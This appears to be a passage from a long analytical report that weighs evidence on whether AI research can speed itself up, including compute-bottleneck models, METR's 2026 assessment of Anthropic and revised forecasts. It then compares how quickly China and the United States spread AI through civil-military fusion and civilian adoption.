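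If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the institutional delays also slow the research. Suppose the 12-month loop has to stop three times while outside organisations try the latest version and report what went wrong. If each trial takes 15 months, as it did for the army's software tool, the loop lasts 57 months. If customers can sign up online and each trial takes one month, the loop lasts 15 months. The dispute is therefore partly about what kind of feedback AI needs and how much.

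The AI Futures Project expects future AI to need much less practice. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so AI need not always take decades. This is a good argument about learning, but proving that a driver is safe takes longer. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a company needs a huge number of miles to show that its cars kill fewer people, however quickly they learned.

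The AI Futures Project also points out that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficient an AI would have to be to learn about society from them. Those conversations could teach an AI a great deal about how people write contracts, but much less about whether the signers regretted them five years later.

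## Evidence on whether AI research can speed itself up

A laboratory that needed nothing from outside could still test its AI's ideas only as fast as its chips allowed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software-only explosion and restates it with a formula economists use to model the output of factories and whole economies.

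### A ceiling on the speed of research

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the computing available for research, L is research labour and Y is the speed of software progress, with today's level of each set to 1. The weight α measures how much computing matters compared with labour, and Davidson sets it at 0.5. The exponent ρ is a measure of how easily a company can replace one with the other. When ρ is below zero, each is of little use without the other.

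There is a ceiling when ρ is negative because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1 and unlimited labour, Y therefore approaches α^(1/ρ). If α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, that limit is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so research could never go more than four times as fast as today, however many AIs worked on it and however clever they were. At ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32.

| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
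|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

These speeds don't account for ideas getting harder to find, which would slow a company down again once it neared its ceiling. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate for American manufacturing implies −0.4, which limits the speed-up to about sixfold. If AI research resembled manufacturing, an intelligence explosion would end early.

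### Opposite answers from the same four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this at AI companies instead of factories. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they looked at how each company changed its mix of the two. A company that can easily replace people with chips should buy many more chips when the price falls.

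Whitfill and Wu report the elasticity of substitution between chips and people, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). A shortage of chips puts a ceiling on research progress only if σ is below 1. The simpler version of their model gives a σ of 2.58, so chips and people replace each other easily and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

The other version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models, on the theory that researchers learn too little from small ones. Computing got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that each of these experiments got more expensive. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a million extra researchers would add nothing unless they could also run more large experiments.

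It's hard to trust either number. If the simpler version were right, taking account of the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed completely. The second version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was a third of what the company used for training. They based that fraction on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. This fixes the number of large experiments by assumption, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

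### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries are a poor guide to AI. They mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands without adding chips. They also measure the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually adapt their methods to whichever input is plentiful. This might take a factory decades, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

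His strongest reply is that research needs experiments, and better software lets companies run more of them on the same chips. When a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and better software doesn't add any of those. But software progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing. That is good evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, since companies also hired many more researchers over the same years.

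Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, which rules out any ρ below −0.3. This opinion draws on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as stopping bad experiments early and improving every part of the software. But the two sides disagree about how much that would achieve, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could say the maximum speed-up is low.

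He settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite bottlenecks, better software alone could match the effect of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. He thinks the exact value of ρ within that range matters little in the early stages, but with 1,000 times the labour, the table's results for −0.2 and 0 already differ threefold.

### Whether the data would run out

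Narayanan and Kapoor object that an AGI would need contact with the world, because they think much of what it must know exists only in workplaces. Forethought replies that a company could put off most of that contact until after the explosion. Today's AI would need an enormous number of examples of every job, but an AI that was superhuman at research could first design a better learning algorithm. For example, the algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is bad at Go. An algorithm that learned from as few examples as a person does could then learn most jobs from data that companies could gather in a few months.

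A company would have to know, from inside its data centre, that the new algorithm would learn nursing as well as it learned programming. Forethought expects the company to have enough real tasks to check this. That seems reasonable for work with quick results, but an algorithm that needs fewer examples wouldn't help much where each result takes years to arrive.

Forethought is more worried about data for AI research. Companies now improve their training data by paying experts, and OpenAI reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once an AI is better than the experts, it has to produce its own superior examples, which takes time and scarce chips. AI also learned today's research methods from millions of articles and programs written by people. No such material will exist for a method that an AI has just invented, so the AI may be worse at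 using its own discoveries than at using methods it learned from people. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

Forethought argues that these handicaps would slow every step by about the same proportion and so wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would take 6, 5 and 4.2 months without the handicaps. If each takes 50% longer, they last 9, 7.5 and 6.3 months, and each is still shorter than the last. But if the delay grew from 50% to 80% to 116%, all three would take about 9 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons for expecting the proportion to stay constant, but it has no measurements from AI systems that have passed the human level.

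Forethought takes another problem more seriously. Some new algorithms work well only in larger models, so a company that couldn't enlarge its models might never discover them. Forethought counts this as a shortage of chips, not data, and thinks it could "very plausibly" block an explosion. Its estimate of r, the ratio that determines whether progress accelerates, already allows for this problem, but a slightly larger allowance would have lowered the median to about 1, the threshold for acceleration.

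### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of these arguments rely on old data or on other industries. The best evidence from inside a company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in.

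The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably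 improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The rise could also be a single jump rather than a lasting change of speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks one could defend that reading by looking only at public models, whose scores jump when Anthropic introduces its Mythos family. But he points out that METR also had scores for unreleased models, and these kept climbing. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well, which would mean a real but smaller acceleration.

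METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster. It thinks AI wasn't the only cause of the faster progress in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a share. One of them said people used to skip an experiment if it took a day or two to set up, and now they try far more ideas. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers saw "signs of life".

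Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed this evidence because the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an economist would need to estimate ρ. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't verify that finding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

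The review had other problems. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. But Mowshowitz says METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration, so they probably weren't looking for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

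### What benchmarks leave unmeasured

The index covers tasks where somebody can state the problem and grade the answer. Researchers also have to decide which problem to work on, whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at the tasks in the index and hardly at all at making these decisions. The later stages of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast depend mostly on such decisions.

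Anthropic's models also get close to full marks on more and more of these benchmarks, so the index increasingly relies on the few hard ones left. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, concluded two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. METR's team didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, so it saw their scores but not how they behaved. Its published figures also don't separate the stages of model training, so a large gain in one stage could hide a bottleneck in the next.

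Anthropic's staff reported a much larger speedup than METR did. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, the company as a whole speeds up much less, because its experiments still take time to run.

### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold gain in labour

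The figure of 12 may be more plausible than it looks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI must speed up a company's researchers far more than twofold to double the company's progress. Cotra works at METR, but she didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Progress comes from more training compute as well as better software. Compute didn't start growing faster, so a doubling in the pace of progress has to come entirely from software. If software normally contributes half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast, and if it contributes two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, in which case the speed-up in software is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Labour must therefore have sped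 up 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises this to roughly 10.

Cotra's calculation uses the square root, which is the ρ = 0 row of the earlier table. That row assumes there is no ceiling, so the calculation can't be used to test for one. METR's result is also weak evidence on this question, as the same formula shows. Suppose AI has multiplied research labour by 12, and software normally contributes half of all progress. Ignoring the loss of easy ideas, overall progress would be 2.2 times as fast at ρ = 0, 2.0 times at −0.2 and 1.7 times at −0.5. All three are well within METR's uncertainty. If AI later multiplied labour by 1,000, overall progress would be about 16, 6 and 2.4 times as fast, respectively.

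Davidson (2026) came to a similar view in *Updates from METR report*, a week after METR's report. He thinks the report rules out the strongest bottlenecks but not ones that appear somewhat later, which he had always found the most plausible. He now expects AI to automate its own research considerably sooner, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, and says it "could go either way". Even without an intelligence explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubts the world could cope with that.

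### The forecasts of November 2026

If the acceleration compounds, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would require each new model to speed up researchers more than the last one did. A speed-up that stayed at tenfold would gradually produce less progress because, as she points out, the easy ideas are used up first.

The AI Futures Project took METR's report as a reason to rewrite its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about what one gets by counting 80% of the extra progress. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given under 4% to a speed-up that large by November 2026. It put them five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although the scenario as a whole had been running behind schedule in July. Kokotajlo had previously given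 even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and the others expected it later. They then estimated new dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
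| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their older model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the methods use recent data from one company. The February date is the least reliable. When a model gives under 4% probability to something that then happens, the few runs that got it right are unusual for that model and may have been right for the wrong reasons. The date moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion, and they published quickly, warning that the new modelling might contain errors.

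Most of the other methods extend recent trends and don't assume that automation will speed up progress further. A sceptic about explosions could therefore accept a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028 and still expect a shortage of chips to slow progress afterwards. Lifland and colleagues go further, giving a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That would leave very little time for bottlenecks to slow progress after the research is automated.

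### Experiments that could settle more of it

It's hard to estimate ρ from records of what companies bought, because a company that expects a breakthrough may hire people and rent chips at the same time. An experiment could avoid this problem by assigning researchers chip budgets at random.

A company might, for example, give half its teams the usual number of chips and the other half a quarter as many. Within each half, some teams would use the latest AI and others a much older one. The company could then see whether the better AI helps as much when chips are scarce. Suppose the better AI multiplies a team's labour by 10. If ρ is 0, the team's progress speeds up 3.2-fold with either number of chips. If ρ is −0.5, the gain is 2.3-fold with plenty of chips but only 1.7-fold with few. If ρ is −0.2, the gains are 2.8-fold and 2.4-fold, and because research results vary so much by luck, the company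 would need a lot of teams to tell a ρ of −0.2 from a ρ of 0.

Another experiment would show whether small tests can replace large ones. Researchers would look for improvements using small models, then try them on increasingly large ones and count how many still worked. If nearly all did, a company could rely on small experiments, and the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate would matter much less.

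Researchers could measure how much past progress came from better data by training four models, one for each pairing of 2023 or 2026 algorithms with 2023 or 2026 training data. If the new data accounted for most of the improvement, much of what forecasters have attributed to better software came from human experts, and an AI that had surpassed those experts couldn't count on the same gains.

Few organisations can run the most informative versions of these tests. Checking that an algorithm works at the largest scale means paying for a training run at that scale, and the companies that can afford one have commercial reasons to keep the result to themselves. A randomised trial would also only measure the effect of perhaps 10 times the labour, where the values in the rows of the first table are still close together, so researchers would have to extrapolate to 1,000 times.

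## Whether civil-military fusion lets China spread AI faster

If adoption sets the pace, the country with the best laboratories may not gain the most from AI. Many American analysts worry that China would gain more, because the Communist Party can direct companies, universities and the army together. Civil-military fusion, or military-civil fusion, is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, industry and talent.

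The argument is strongest for the steps that take longest in the United States. An American company can withdraw from a military project, as Google did from Maven, and Congress can refuse to fund one. Chinese leaders face neither problem. If they wanted one company's software in every brigade, they could in principle order the company to supply it, a state bank to finance it and a university to train the operators in the same week.

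Farrow argues in *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* that fusion lets Beijing "rapidly and efficiently" turn investment in technology into military applications. Lee (2025) credits it in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* with speeding up the modernisation of China's armed forces, the PLA. Plumb and Horowitz, who think adoption will decide which country's military wins the AI race, wrote in 2025 that Chinese adoption was accelerating while the Pentagon was stuck in experiments. Mike Pence went further when he was American vice president, saying that companies in China must share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat".

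### What fusion consists of

Chinese leaders have wanted to integrate civilian and military industry for decades. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy with a central commission to oversee it. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, treats this repeated attention as a sign of weakness, since leaders wouldn't keep relaunching a policy that had worked.

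| Part of the policy | Aim | Practice, according to Kania and Laskai |
|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | More than 35 funds since 2015, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion | Some funds may not have raised or spent what they claimed, and some money may go back to state arms makers |
| Procurement platforms | Let private firms see and bid for military work | More competition, but old habits remain |
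| Licences | Allow private firms to develop and make weapons | Only about 1,000 private firms had the main licence in 2016, and foreign investment disqualifies a firm |
| Local zones and outreach teams | Bring the army close to technology firms | Policies vary from place to place |
| Legal duties | Oblige everyone to support national security | The duties are vague, and a law specifically on fusion had been stuck in drafting for years |

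Kania and Laskai found no law that required companies to take part in civil-military fusion. The investor Peter Thiel had claimed that a constitutional amendment required all Chinese research to be shared with the army, but he was apparently referring to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members and lists fusion as one of several strategies.

The party doesn't need a law to force a company to hand something over, but the company can comply in unhelpful ways. When regulators demanded user data from Didi, a ride-hailing company, it eventually printed the data out on paper. A reluctant company has even more room to do this with military AI, because after an official seizes a program, the army will still need the company's engineers to connect it to other systems, correct its errors and update it for years.

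Chinese experts quoted by Kania and Laskai estimated that only 2% of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, compared with less than 1% in 2010. That is slow progress for a policy with so much political support. Many of these experts thought the United States had fused its civilian and military sectors most successfully.

### Who wins the army's AI contracts

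Those estimates predate the current wave of AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two of these contracts.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total value published | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
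| Firms that don't report state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned firms | Not given here | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

Firms without reported state ownership made up nearly three quarters of the 338, and two thirds of them were founded after 2010. This is evidence that the army now buys from firms beyond its traditional suppliers. But state-owned firms received about 63% of the money, and 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state firms or research institutes with defence ties.

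The line between private and state firms is also blurry. The most successful "private" supplier, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the AI company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek sold its stake to buyers who included its own executives. Sichuan Tengden is one of the first firms without reported state ownership known to have sold the army a complete combat drone, the TB-001. Its founder had previously designed fighter aircraft at a state institute. An experienced engineer leaving a slow organisation to start a faster one could be fusion working as intended, but American engineers do the same without a national strategy.

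McFaul and colleagues found that all three types of supplier won slightly over 60% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, which suggests that state firms face some competition. But the notices list only the three most competitive bidders, so weaker bidders are missing. Classified contracts, which probably include much of the most important work, are missing too. The study can't establish whether fusion caused the change, because China's private technology industry was growing quickly anyway.

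A contract also doesn't show that the military has fielded a system. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals and found it seeking AI for every domain of war, including tools to help commanders make decisions and software to combine data from different sensors. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* adds drone swarms and deepfake tools to the list. These documents are good evidence of ambition, but the Pentagon also has a long list of requests, so they don't show that China is adopting AI faster.

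### Secrecy, purges and DeepSeek

Many of the PLA's problems would be familiar to American officials. State arms makers protect their monopolies, private firms struggle to meet secrecy requirements, and officers have sometimes chosen old suppliers because of friendship or bribes. The PLA also has little combat data of its own to train AI on, since it last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam.

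Corruption reaches the people who run procurement. Li Shangfu headed the army's equipment department from 2017 to 2022 and then became defence minister. He lost that post in October 2023, and the party later expelled him for bribery. In October 2025 it expelled nine more senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two generals directly below Xi in the military hierarchy. Removing corrupt officers could help better suppliers win contracts. It could also make the remaining officers afraid to approve unusual purchases, and buying from a young AI company is often unusual.

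So far, the purges haven't visibly stopped the army from buying AI. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (they report 16%). Their total value rose by 12.5%. Purchases might have grown faster without the purges, but nobody can tell from these numbers.

New AI models can enter Chinese military projects quickly. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025, and the next month Norinco, a state arms maker, presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Reuters later found about a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. However, the vehicle and tenders don't show that the army uses DeepSeek routinely.

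DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so an army can copy a model onto an isolated network without a contract or help from the company. It also can't lose access in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. This advantage has little to do with fusion, and American forces could download the same kind of model. Either army would still have to find the chips, connect its data and train its people.

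### Ding's diffusion deficit

Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise by spreading technology widely, and he thinks China is bad at this. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that assessments of China pay too much attention to its inventions. A country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is much better at producing new technology than at getting it into general use.

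His warning is based on the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite and by 1970 spent a larger share of its income on research than the United States did. Yet the CIA concluded in 1969 that no major branch of Soviet industry used technology as advanced, on average, as its Western equivalent. The Soviet government could direct factories at least as firmly as Beijing can, so the power to give orders evidently doesn't guarantee that technology will spread.

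In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding cites an index of access to and use of information technology that put China 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States. He also counted universities able to train ordinary AI engineers, including any with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, China had 29 and the United States had 159.

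This evidence is getting old, and it may miss where China is strongest. A national ranking averages rich coastal cities with poor villages, but an AI-equipped factory only needs good connections at its own site. China has also installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year since 2021, although Ding lists slow adoption of them among its weaknesses. And the count of universities doesn't show much about how many engineers each one trains or how many engineers learn on the job.

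In a *South China Morning Post* interview reposted in *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding still expects a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. But Ding (2023) told American senators that his testimony was mainly about economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A country can have a diffusion deficit and still equip a few elite units very well.

### AI Plus

Beijing is trying to fix the civilian side of the problem. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The armed forces aren't one of the six. According to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the plan aims for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90%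 by 2030. It also aims for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that AI had reached more than 80% of China's key industries by December 2026, according to the government's planning agency. This doesn't mean China has met its 2027 target early, because that target is for devices and agents, not industries. Either number could also be high even if use is shallow. If one camera that checks for scratches is enough for a factory to count, an industry could reach 80% while nearly all its work stayed the same.

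China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reports that China's AI industry grew by 40% in 2025 to more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion). But this figure measures what AI companies produce, not how much their customers have changed the way they work.

The more promising part of the plan is a network of over 30 national pilot bases, where companies can test AI in realistic settings and turn what works into standards. One in Jinan will test 20 uses of AI in industrial software. At the Pentagon, successful pilots often end because nobody has arranged the next step, which these bases are meant to do. They also address Ding's criticism, because common standards help new methods spread.

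Cheap open models also help AI spread. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

### Whether Beijing wants AGI first

China's emphasis on adoption has persuaded many observers that it isn't trying to reach AGI first. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says China is "running a different kind of race" (quoted in Culbreth, 2026, *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*).

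*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) divides experts into those who expect AGI soon, those who expect AI to spread one sector at a time, and those who suspect a bubble. Webster puts few Chinese figures in the first group, though DeepSeek is an important exception. Chinese technologists have reason to keep quiet even if they privately expect AGI, because the Communist Party may see it as a rival source of power. Webster also notes that China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States and reportedly leaving many of them unused.

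None of this rules out a hidden effort. Webster cites Julian Gewirtz's warning that China may be covertly committed to getting AGI first. According to the South China Morning Post, AI Plus stops short of pursuing AGI, but its attention to basic AI capabilities suggests larger ambitions. Companies may also want something different from the government. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said AGI was only a beginning and the goal was superintelligence.

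A government that can't buy enough advanced chips also has a good reason to emphasise adoption, whatever it would prefer. If the emphasis comes from a shortage, it could change as soon as the shortage ends. The data centres are therefore better evidence than the speeches, but they only show what China was doing in 2025, before the recent acceleration of AI research in America. Chinese leaders have access to the same forecasts as everyone else and may have changed their plans since then.

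### The United States and China compared

The two militaries publish such different information that their spending can't be compared directly. The Chinese award notices that listed a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, less than half of what the Pentagon may spend on Palantir's Maven software alone by 2029. But the Maven figure is a ceiling for future spending, while the Chinese total leaves out classified work and the quarter of published awards with no listed price. Chinese engineers also cost less, so the same amount of money buys more of their work.

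The evidence on how long it takes to field a system is limited to scattered cases, and no public dataset tracks Chinese military AI projects from requirement to routine use. The Pentagon's software for linking command centres took two years to spread worldwide. Japan spotted a TB-001 aircraft near Okinawa in August 2021, about five years after its maker, Sichuan Tengden, was founded. Comparing software with an aircraft doesn't show whether the United States or China fields systems faster.

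Civilian surveys are more plentiful, but they contradict one another:

| What the survey counts | United States | China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 | 65% | 83% | CSIS |
| Large companies running AI | About a third | Half | Gradient Flow |
| Companies that have adopted AI | 78% | Under 15% | ChinAI |
| People using generative AI, late 2025 | 54.6% of working-age adults | 42.8% of the whole population | China Innovation Watch |

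CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes from such contradictions that China may have no advantage in diffusion. Gradient Flow's *The Real AI Race* argues that it does, noting that many Chinese hospitals connected DeepSeek's models to their systems within weeks. The biggest American lead in the table is also the least reliable, because Ding, who relayed it in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, could confirm the American number but not the Chinese one.

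China Innovation Watch takes the last row to mean that China is behind, but the two percentages are shares of different populations. About two thirds of Chinese people are of working age. If nine in ten of China's 602 million users are among them, the Chinese rate for that age group is about 58%, slightly ahead of the American one. However, The Wire China cites a Microsoft estimate that only 16.3% of people in China used generative AI in 2025. The publication suggests that official-looking user counts may be too high because companies build AI into popular apps, where people may use it unintentionally.

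The most relevant measure for a war is how many units have been equipped with AI, but there are no figures to compare. The Pentagon at least reports how many people use Maven, but the PLA publishes no equivalent number. Analysts who say that China fields military AI faster are therefore inferring it from the party's powers and what the army seeks to buy.

### What fast adoption would be worth in an intelligence explosion

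China could trail in the laboratory and still give its soldiers better models if its army fields them faster. In an invented example, American laboratories are five months ahead, the American army takes 24 months to field a model, and the Chinese army takes 12. American soldiers then use models 24 months behind the American frontier, while Chinese soldiers use models 17 months behind it.

Suppose an American company automates its research and progresses ten times as fast, while Chinese laboratories continue as before. For two years, American military units would still receive models from before the acceleration, so soldiers wouldn't notice a difference. The first of the new models would reach them in the 25th month, and China's advantage would disappear within weeks. It would disappear much sooner if an American agency could use the new AI for hacking without waiting for the army.

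Theft would reverse the result. If Chinese spies stole the best American model a year into the acceleration, Chinese soldiers would have it in month 24 and American soldiers in month 36. Until American units began to catch up, China would be using that model against an army with older AI. Fast adoption therefore helps a country more when it can obtain another country's models than when it has to build its own with too few chips.

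Fast adoption might also help China build better AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AGI requires long experience of real workplaces, a country with AI in most of its factories and hospitals would have more of that experience to learn from. But a hospital can run an open Chinese model such as DeepSeek on its own computers without sending anything back to the company, so the openness that helps the model spread can also keep its developers from learning how well it works.

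## Signs that would tell the two paths apart

New evidence settles an argument only if people decide beforehand what it would mean. A good signpost therefore has a threshold and a date, and is more likely under one view than the other. "AI keeps getting better" meets none of these conditions. A better signpost would be an outside evaluator finding, by the end of 2027, that some company's models are improving at least four times as fast as they were before October 2025. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

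Suppose that people who expect research to set the pace give this sign a probability of 0.6, people who expect adoption to set the pace give it 0.2, and a reader starts at even odds. Imagine 100 possible worlds, with research setting the pace in 50 and adoption in the other 50. The sign appears in 30 of the research worlds and 10 of the adoption worlds, so a reader who sees it should put the chance of being in a research world at 30 out of 40:

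0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

If 2027 ends without the sign, 20 research worlds and 40 adoption worlds remain, and the chance of the research path falls to 33%. Without a deadline, the reader could always keep waiting for the sign and would never have a reason to lower that chance.

The reader might then see a second sign, such as an AI that chooses experiments ten times as efficiently as human experts. If this sign had the same odds as the first and were independent of it, 18 research worlds and 2 adoption worlds would remain, making the research share 90%. But one very strong model could easily produce both signs. If nine in ten of the worlds with fast-improving models also have the efficient experimenter, regardless of what sets the pace, 27 research worlds and 9 adoption worlds remain. The research share is still 75%, so the second sign adds no evidence. Much of the recent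 evidence about research has this problem because it comes from tests of the same few Claude models.

### What AI companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They include the share of research spending that goes to computing, how researchers divide their time, the number of researchers, and a list of the actions AI may take without human approval.

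Most of these metrics track the share of research that AI does. Both sides expect that share to rise, so a rise is only weak evidence for either path. The share can also be a poor guide to speed. If AI instantly does 95% of the work on a project, the remaining 5% limits the speed-up to 20-fold. At 99% the limit is 100-fold, although the metric has risen by only four percentage points. Chan and colleagues warn that a single task that still needs humans could hold back the research as a whole, and that automating it might barely change the metrics.

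The closest measure of research speed is the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed benchmark score. If AI is accelerating research, that fall should get steeper. But the measure doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, and it doesn't show whether the best achievable score is rising.

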